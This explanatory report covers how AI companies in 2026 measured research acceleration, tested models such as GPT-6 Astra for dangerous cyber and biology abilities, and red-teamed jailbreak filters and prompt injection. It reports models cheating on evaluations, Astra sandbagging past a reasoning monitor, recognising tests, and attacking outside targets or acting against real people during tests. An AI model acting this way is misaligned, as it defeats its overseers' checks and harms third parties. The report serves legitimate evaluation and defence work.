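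Anthropic wrote in the public version that the signs pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one set of figures. "Less than 2" was therefore accurate, but METR reasonably thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

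In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed what METR calls the "early warning threshold". Both can be true because the threshold concerns the pace of progress. Faster research could bring dangerous abilities sooner, but the models already in use may not have them. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

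On the same day, METR published a broader study of how the company's research had sped up by October. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The benchmark evidence shows why the range was so wide. In METR's main analysis, a score combining many tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A slow period before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was.

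The estimate also depended on which models METR could see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Including the unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The cause of the increase was even harder to establish. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. It judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. Brinsa notes that this estimate was subjective and that Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which shows that personal productivity can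 differ greatly from the pace of progress.

Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress can depend on the comparison used. If progress is running at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate. The actual pace is therefore double the old one but only about 1.7 times the pace without AI. Anthropic's policy requires a doubling on both comparisons, so this example would fall short, though the inputs are too uncertain for such a rough calculation to settle the question.

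Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, came to a firmer view. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. She read METR's findings as suggesting that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### How the threshold could be met when no model had met it

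Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. On 2 November it added a warning to its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed another amendment saying it had determined that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company's explanation that it based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

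The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also wrote that the model did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research staff.

Both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about the pace of improvement across many. Models can improve at twice the old pace even if none of them can do all of a researcher's work. Anthropic's policy also lets the company count a doubling it expects but hasn't yet observed, so it can meet the threshold before it has a model that shows the change. Still, a customer who read only the system card would probably have thought the company was below the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on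 its policy page.

Companies have good reason to count expected progress, because benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is finished. A company that waits for a clear trend will learn about an acceleration late, and Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that this had already happened to it. The evidence may also be getting weaker as models improve. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

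However, outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models, to avoid helping other developers move faster. As Zinner observes, the prospectus does not identify the models Anthropic has in mind, or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them and when. Readers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic is right to think it has met its threshold.

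It is also unclear which of Anthropic's promises now apply. Anthropic must get a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. If no current model crosses it, this requirement may not apply yet. Anthropic's promise to delay development when it has a clear lead also covers a highly capable model that it "will imminently develop". In the November filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

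## How is a model tested for dangerous abilities before release?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, describes a set of capability evaluations in detail. Several outside organisations also tested Astra.

### The steps of an evaluation

Testers start from the threat model and look for the step most likely to stop an attacker. OpenAI thinks a main obstacle for novices who want to make a known biological weapon is laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that scientists learn by doing experiments and rarely write down. For the High threshold, it therefore tests whether a model can work out why laboratory procedures have gone wrong. The Critical threshold concerns experts making something new, so there OpenAI tests whether a model can predict how biological designs will behave.

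The testers then build tasks whose answers the model can't have memorised. For a set called TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they changed at least several of its steps. They wrote three questions about each procedure, describing a realistic mistake and the failed result, and other experts reviewed the questions.

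Testers also need a version of the model that will answer, because a refusal reveals nothing about what the model knows. For its most sensitive biology tests, OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version, which almost never refuses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a similar version of Astra with the company's filters switched off. (Companies test the refusals and filters separately.)

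The model then gets tools, time and repeated attempts. In one biology test, Astra could search the web, write programs and run them. In OpenAI's longest hacking tests, it could also direct up to 64 helper agents.

Scoring these tests is hard because models find shortcuts. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. OpenAI had a similar problem with a biology test in which models had to identify which of five candidate proteins worked. The testers kept secret that only one did, but some versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test software. OpenAI is retiring that test. On a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, OpenAI gives credit only if a second model confirms that the first used the intended security flaw.

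A model's test score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Twelve PhD scientists took TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI set its "indicative threshold" at 36.4%, the score of an expert who did better than 80% of the group. OpenAI had no expert scores for the newer tests of biological design, so it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It admits that setting these thresholds is difficult. A separate trial is needed to compare what novices can do with the model's help and what they can do alone.

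Finally, the company publishes the results and its conclusion in the system card. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement.

### Why weak elicitation gives false comfort

A raw score can be misleading when a model refuses questions or answers them only in part. On one OpenAI set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%. But it had refused or only partly answered many of the questions. When OpenAI counted those refusals and partial answers as correct, the score rose to 90%.

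The adjusted score is an upper limit, since Astra might have got some of the questions it refused wrong. SecureBio instead leaves refusals out of the calculation, which on OpenAI's figures would give 38 correct answers out of 44, or about 86%. Both methods put the model above the experts, although its raw score was below theirs.

Running a test only a few times can mislead in the same way. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. At that rate, a tester who tried only once would have a 70% chance of seeing it fail, but a real attacker can keep trying.

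AISI found that an agent's measured ability also depends on how much computing it can use, and that raising the limit even changed how fast the best models seemed to be improving. For an estimate in February 2026, AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, with that cap, the length of hacking tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated eight months.

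Testers have to stop somewhere, so a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the effort they made.

### Question sets

Question sets are the cheapest tests, and companies can easily repeat them on each new model. The table shows Astra's results on the four question sets that OpenAI used for the High threshold in biology.

| Question set | Questions | Expert score used as threshold | Astra, raw score | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
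|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Each question in the virology set lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false ones. The 36 virology experts who took the test averaged 22%.

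With refusals counted as correct, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. That rating seems right, though these scores come only from written answers.

The results were different on the design tests for the Critical threshold. In one, Astra received data on 5,000 variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy and had to predict how well 1,100 others would assemble. The score measures how closely the predicted ranking matches the real one, with 1 as a perfect match. Astra scored 0.528, almost the same as OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and below the threshold of 0.600. A simple baseline using a freely available protein model scored 0.288.

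Removing refusals didn't always raise a model's score. On a test about changes to a human protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher figure, which is sensible when the aim is to find the most a model can do.

### Trials with novices

The most direct way to measure how much a model helps people is a novice-gain trial, which companies usually call an "uplift" study. Researchers randomly divide beginners into two groups and give both the same harmless task. One group can use the model, and the other has only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. The difference in their results is an estimate of how much the model helped.

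Such trials can reveal things that question sets miss, such as whether beginners understand the advice and can carry it out. But they are slow and need a lot of people. Suppose 20 out of 100 novices complete a task with a search engine, and 30 out of 100 do so with the model. Chance could easily produce a gap this large, and the true effect might be anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 22 percentage points.

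It is hard to get clear results from a laboratory trial in time for a release. Anthropic ran a long trial, but more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended, and the results were ambiguous. OpenAI rated Astra High using earlier laboratory trials and new question sets, and wrote that further trials "may ultimately change this conclusion", so the rating is partly a prediction of what a trial would find.

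### Expert testing

Experts can explore possibilities that a fixed test does not cover and judge whether an impressive answer would work. SecureBio gave one of Astra's answers full marks on both criteria, which no model had achieved before on that test. Its expert reviewers then found possible problems with efficiency and reliability, so it remained unclear whether the answer would work in practice.

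OpenAI's own security experts had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours. These results are strong evidence for the Critical rating because the software was real and the experts contributed no ideas.

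Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top "Elite" category.

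Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into hardened software. Both findings can be correct because the two groups used different targets and conditions. OpenAI was right to give more weight to the successes, since the tests are meant to show whether the model can carry out such attacks at all.

### Long agent tasks

A long agent task tests whether a model can plan, recover from mistakes and keep going without help. To test for AI self-improvement, OpenAI used 41 real bugs from its own research that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra fixed 78% of them, which was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability.

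To test hacking ability, testers build cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed a range with 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps across ten attempts, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps lets testers see progress before any model completes the range.

The tests themselves can cause harm. In an incident described by OpenAI, AISI had switched off the filters and deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. AISI reported that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", and it has since tightened the security of its tests. At Irregular, a configuration error gave models internet access during tests that were meant to be isolated. Cutting off the internet makes such incidents less likely but also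 makes the test less like a real attack.

### The December 2026 cyber test

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network had modern protections and, unlike the range from April, no deliberately planted way in.

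The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems without further guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

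*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, although news headlines said the model had beaten the test in five hours. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap behind AISI's February estimate, so at least half of its runs would have failed under that cap.

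Several conditions made the task easier:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
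- An error in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The result still shows that these models can get through a fairly well-protected network on their own. The setup error probably helped, but it can't fully explain their success, because Sol failed on the same range. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

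The test doesn't show that the models would succeed against active defenders, who might have many chances to notice an intruder over 15 hours. It also doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the safeguards on. Zero Energy was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems. These differences from most companies' networks could make an attack easier or harder.

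Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. AISI thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

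### When models outgrow the tests

AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). Strong models can still be compared by speed and cost on this range, but their success rates can hardly go any higher.

This problem, called saturation, has affected many of the tests that companies rely on. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspects that the score is too high because Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that.

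OpenAI has mainly responded by replacing old tests with new ones. It rebuilt ExploitBench with flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a small company's blog. OpenAI has also retired two older hacking tests and is considering retiring two of its four question sets for High biological risk. Several of its design tests now use unpublished laboratory data. Anthropic turned to its laboratory trial when its biology tests became saturated.

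Newer tests can measure some of the progress that older ones no longer can, but their results are harder to interpret. The older question sets came with human experts' scores for comparison, whereas OpenAI calls its thresholds for the new design tests preliminary. A model that scores below one of these thresholds probably hasn't reached the dangerous level, but the precise scores make the evidence look stronger than it is.

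### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. It could hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only because it has detected the test.

Testers check whether a model mentions being tested in the reasoning it writes before it answers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra did so in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 28% at the high setting. The rate was lower when OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its own staff, at 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol.

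OpenAI also tested whether Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, if told to. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra lowered its score from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this on its own, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it did so in the tests used for its ratings.

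Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled out using it, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and AISI could not tell whether it would have attacked real targets.

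OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. In the replayed coding tasks, a second model compared Astra's simulated session with the original and mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would be mistaken about 50% of the time. OpenAI also checked whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better behaviour on those tasks. After it excluded every case in which Astra or Sol mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol.

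That check is useful, but it can only remove cases in which a model writes down its suspicion. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning than Sol, and AISI found that it could solve much harder maths problems without writing any reasoning. It may therefore recognise some tests without writing that it has done so. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs methods that don't depend on written reasoning, and is studying ways to monitor activity inside the model. Anthropic has the same worry about its own models, but argues in its August risk report that it might still prevent a catastrophe if it had missed a serious flaw.

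### When there is too little time

Companies test a model several times before they release it, and they may have to act before the results are complete. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that Astra had done well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out a Critical rating. The company stepped up its security and safeguard testing while the evaluation continued. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

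Outside testers had much less time. Apollo had three days, and could read Astra's reasoning for only two of them. It found little misbehaviour, but warned that this was not substantial evidence either way, because the testing was short and the model often recognised the tests. AISI ran out of time for its planned tests of how well monitors could follow Astra through long tasks. OpenAI published both limitations and released the model.

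How much a missing test matters depends on what the company has already assumed. Once OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, further hacking tests could not have raised the rating, so OpenAI lost little by releasing the model before they were finished. AISI published its Zero Energy results almost three months after the release. The gaps in the tests of Astra's behaviour matter more, because OpenAI cited the model's good behaviour as a reason to release it even though it had become harder to monitor.

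## How does a company test its defences?

A company tests its safeguards by leaving them switched on and having people or software try to get past them. The two main threats are customers misusing the chatbot and someone stealing the model weights. Defences against misuse are much easier to test, because testers can attack a chatbot thousands of times a day and count how often they succeed.

### What the tests measure

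The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. Testers first have to decide what counts as harmful, since a chatbot can appear to cooperate and still give useless advice. In Anthropic's method, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a model lists the points that a full answer to each question would contain. An answer counts as harmful if it covers at least half as many of those points as an answer from a model without safeguards.

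Automatic judges make mistakes, so some testers use several. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence attacked three Anthropic models with four families of automated jailbreak, using 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of five AI models then reviewed every apparent success and counted it only if at least four agreed. The institute used the same panel for all three models, so a change of judge can't explain any difference between their scores. Requiring four votes removes false alarms but probably also discards some real successes.

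A filter that blocked every message would have an attack success rate of zero, so testers also measure how often the system refuses harmless requests. Companies can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless or low-risk requests that it blocks because they look too much like dangerous ones. It set a wider margin for hacking requests on Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, than on earlier models. The filters should allow requests to fix a known bug and block requests to write ransomware. They also block penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a system with its owner's permission, because Anthropic can't yet tell reliably who has permission.

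Anthropic also made Fable 5's biology filter very broad at launch, because building a more precise one first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It later rewrote the filter's rules to let through more harmless work. A low average refusal rate can hide this kind of overblocking, since most people never ask about biology but a biologist may run into the filter every day.

Testers also measure how much effort a jailbreak takes, in hours or in attempts, and whether the same jailbreak works on many questions. A jailbreak that works on most questions in a subject is called universal. Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks the most likely to lead to real harm. Someone trying to make a weapon needs answers to a long series of questions, and if each answer took a new trick and another 30 hours, many people would give up.

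A jailbreak can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, and its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who got past the filters this way would receive much worse advice, although the gap between the two results suggests that somebody could find a jailbreak that lowers the model's performance less.

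Anthropic has proposed combining some of these measures in a draft severity scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. Staff may raise the resulting score but not lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0, whatever its other features.

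The scale therefore measures marginal risk. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find a software flaw called Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but a dangerous ability could score lower as rival models improve without becoming any less dangerous.

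### Who attacks the system

A company's own staff can start testing early and know how the safeguards work, but they may share the blind spots of the colleagues who built them, so companies also bring in outside testers. Anthropic gave early versions of its filters to AISI and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. Testers from the two governments found a range of weaknesses, some before release and some after. One was a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign part of the system.

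Outsiders can test monitoring as well as filters. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system that Anthropic uses to watch its own AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

Bug bounties bring in many more people. The company publishes a target, such as a set of forbidden questions, and pays anyone who gets the system to answer them. Participants earn money only if they succeed, so they have a strong reason to keep trying. They also probably have a wider variety of ideas than a small team would. But a bounty attracts people who want the prize and accept the rules. A well-funded attacker may have more expertise, more time and no wish to report what they find.

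Automated attacks use software, often another AI model, to write attempts, analyse the replies and try again. They are fast and can run continuously. Companies can rerun them on every new version of a filter, whereas repeating a bounty takes weeks.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented safeguards of any AI company. They are filters meant mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules for what the filters should allow and block, separate from the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making banned chemical weapons. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial examples and trained the filters on them.

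The first version, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, used one filter to check the user's message and another to check the model's reply. In Anthropic's tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters also added 23% to the computing cost and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues say made the system hard to use in practice.

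A public challenge tested the filters harder. From 3 to 10 February 2025, 339 people held more than 300,000 exchanges with a protected demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams earned a total of $55,000, and their successes included a universal jailbreak. The filters had done well against a fixed set of attacks, but when hundreds of people could change their approach after each failure, some got past them in less than eight days.

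### The 2026 system

Further testing revealed two general weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, so the first filter missed it. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, which looked harmless to a filter that checked it without the question.

Anthropic's new design deals with both by checking the question and answer together. An "exchange classifier" scores the conversation repeatedly as the model writes its reply, and can stop the reply partway through. This made disguised answers easier to spot, but took 50% more computing power than the older design.

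Anthropic then reduced the computing needed by using two stages. A small filter checks everything and passes suspicious conversations to a larger one. The small filter can raise many false alarms because they lead only to a second check, not a refusal. In the first version, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. While a chatbot writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful. The chatbot has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example using Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate filter needs about 8 billion.

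A single odd token could set off a simple probe, so Anthropic trained its probe on the average score over 16 tokens. The training also gave more weight to the parts of a conversation that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Otherwise it would have penalised the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful conversation.

The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter. The system then adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the larger filter's score and blocks the conversation if the total is too high. Combining the two scores helps because the probe and the larger filter tend to make different mistakes, while two ordinary filters trained on the same data are more likely to miss the same attack.

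The table compares the designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that got harmful answers to at least six of eight test questions about weapons.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
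| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version is much cheaper. It would add less than 1% to the cost of running the chatbot, assuming the older design in the table added about as much computing as the 2025 system did. When Anthropic had the final version score a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, it refused about one request in 2,000. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the rate of wrongful refusals was probably a little lower. However, the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than the separate filters did.

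The evidence on security is weaker because testers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the final system were no better than the older one, testers would have found between three and four on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of model matters little because the filters provide most of the protection.

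Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find. Anthropic reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that gets the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Sharma and colleagues had used a looser definition, under which a jailbreak is universal if it consistently works on a majority of questions. The serious jailbreak worked on at least six of the eight, so it seems to be universal under that looser definition.

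The two-stage design without a probe also passed the bounty test, since no participant got answers to all eight questions with a single jailbreak. But expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Passing a bounty test therefore mostly reflects what the participants were able to do.

### Automated attacks against bounty hunters

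Anthropic worried that it might one day have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its bounties and existing tests could imitate. In October 2026 it published details of how the automated system in its roadmap goal had compared with the bounties that ran on its biological weapons filters from 20 April to 11 September.

The automated system and the bounty hunters faced the same eight questions and three generations of filters, making 24 combinations. Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

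The results are strikingly consistent, although the 24 are not fully independent because the same eight questions appear three times. Anthropic plans to publish more details later. Outsiders don't yet know how much computing the system used, or whether it had information that the bounty hunters lacked, such as the filters' scores, which could have given it an unfair advantage.

This means Anthropic can now look for weaknesses in a new filter within two days. But if a company can automate this work, a capable attacker may be able to as well, and the hours that human testers needed would then overstate how hard the filters are to beat.

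### What thousands of failed attacks can prove

Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail. The true success rate might be zero, or it might be slightly above zero and the testers saw no successes by chance.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which equals 5% when np is about 3. The upper bound is therefore about 3/n, or about 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 attempts that all fail.

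Attackers can try repeatedly, so even a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would give someone who made 1,000 independent attempts a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper bound down to one in a million, testers would need about 3 million attempts without a success.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that real attacks resemble the test attacks, but neither is true when attackers adapt. An attacker learns from each refusal which approaches to drop and which to improve, so the thousandth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Attackers also share discoveries. Once one of them has a universal jailbreak, the success rate for everyone who copies it can jump from almost zero to nearly 100% until the company fixes the problem.

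Test attempts are also often less varied than their number suggests. If 3,000 prompts are small variations on three ideas, testers have learned about only three ideas. The formula can't be applied directly to the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system, both for this reason and because one person succeeded.

Some differences between bounty tests and real attacks favour the company. A bounty hunter may fail thousands of times without consequences, while the company may notice a real attacker and close the account. When attackers adapt, the time skilled testers need to break the defences is probably more informative than the success rate per attempt, though those times are often self-reported and can become outdated as tools improve.

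Even extensive testing can miss ways around a model's safeguards, as happened with Fable 5. Before its release, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Somebody later reported a narrower way past the hacking filters. Anthropic (2026) found that the demonstration involved only routine defensive work and that several other models, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic still trained a new filter to block it. Fable 5 returned with extra restrictions on 1 July 2026, after US export controls had forced the company to suspend it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

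### Instructions hidden in web pages and files

A chatbot that reads web pages, emails or files can come across instructions that an attacker has planted there. A page about hotels might contain instructions, invisible to a human reader, to send the user's private data to a stranger. Researchers call this prompt injection. The instructions don't come from the user, so a safeguard that checks only for harmful requests from users may miss them.

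Developers test for this by setting up an ordinary task, such as summarising a document, and hiding an instruction in the material. They record whether the chatbot follows it, ideally in a closed environment with fake accounts and data. A chatbot that ignored every instruction in a file would be safe from this attack but not very useful, so developers also need to check that it can still do the job when a document contains legitimate instructions, such as a recipe or a guide to installing software.

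An attack with a low success rate can still do harm because one attacker can reach many people. If an instruction planted in a page worked only 1% of the time but 10,000 chatbots read the page, it would take control of about 100 of them. A good test includes attackers who revise the hidden text after each failure, because a real attacker needs only one version that works and can then leave it in place.

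Anthropic has considered a more elaborate attack, in which someone takes over an agent that is exempt from the usual filters and uses it for work on biological weapons. The company thinks it extremely unlikely that an attacker would get serious help this way. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* highlights one of the reasons, which is that anyone who could reliably take over other people's agents could already use them to get free computing for ordinary work. That would be easier and very profitable, yet nobody is known to have done it on a large scale.

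The argument is clever but fairly weak. Thieves who had such a method would try to hide it, and someone planning an attack might need only a few agents for a short time. The argument also depends on companies being able to notice the theft.

### Filters that are switched off

Even a strong filter gives no protection on traffic where the company has turned it off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking filters for biology did not run on traffic from contractors who rate and write conversations to help train its models. About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 someone with dangerous intentions could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

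The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the records of what the filters would have flagged, so nobody saw a warning. Anthropic later had a model search the stored conversations. The model flagged 62 that were not from red-teaming, and the company found no sign of worrying misuse in them.

Months of red-teaming on the public chatbot could not have revealed this, but a much simpler test probably would have. Staff could regularly take a request that the filters are known to block, send it through every route into the model, and check that it is blocked each time.

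### How strongly companies protect the weights

A company can't take back stolen model weights or cut off the thief's access by closing an account, so it needs to prevent the theft. Developers use RAND's five security levels to describe how well they can do this. Each level is defined by the strongest attackers it should usually stop.

| RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop | Use in current frameworks |
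|---|---|---|
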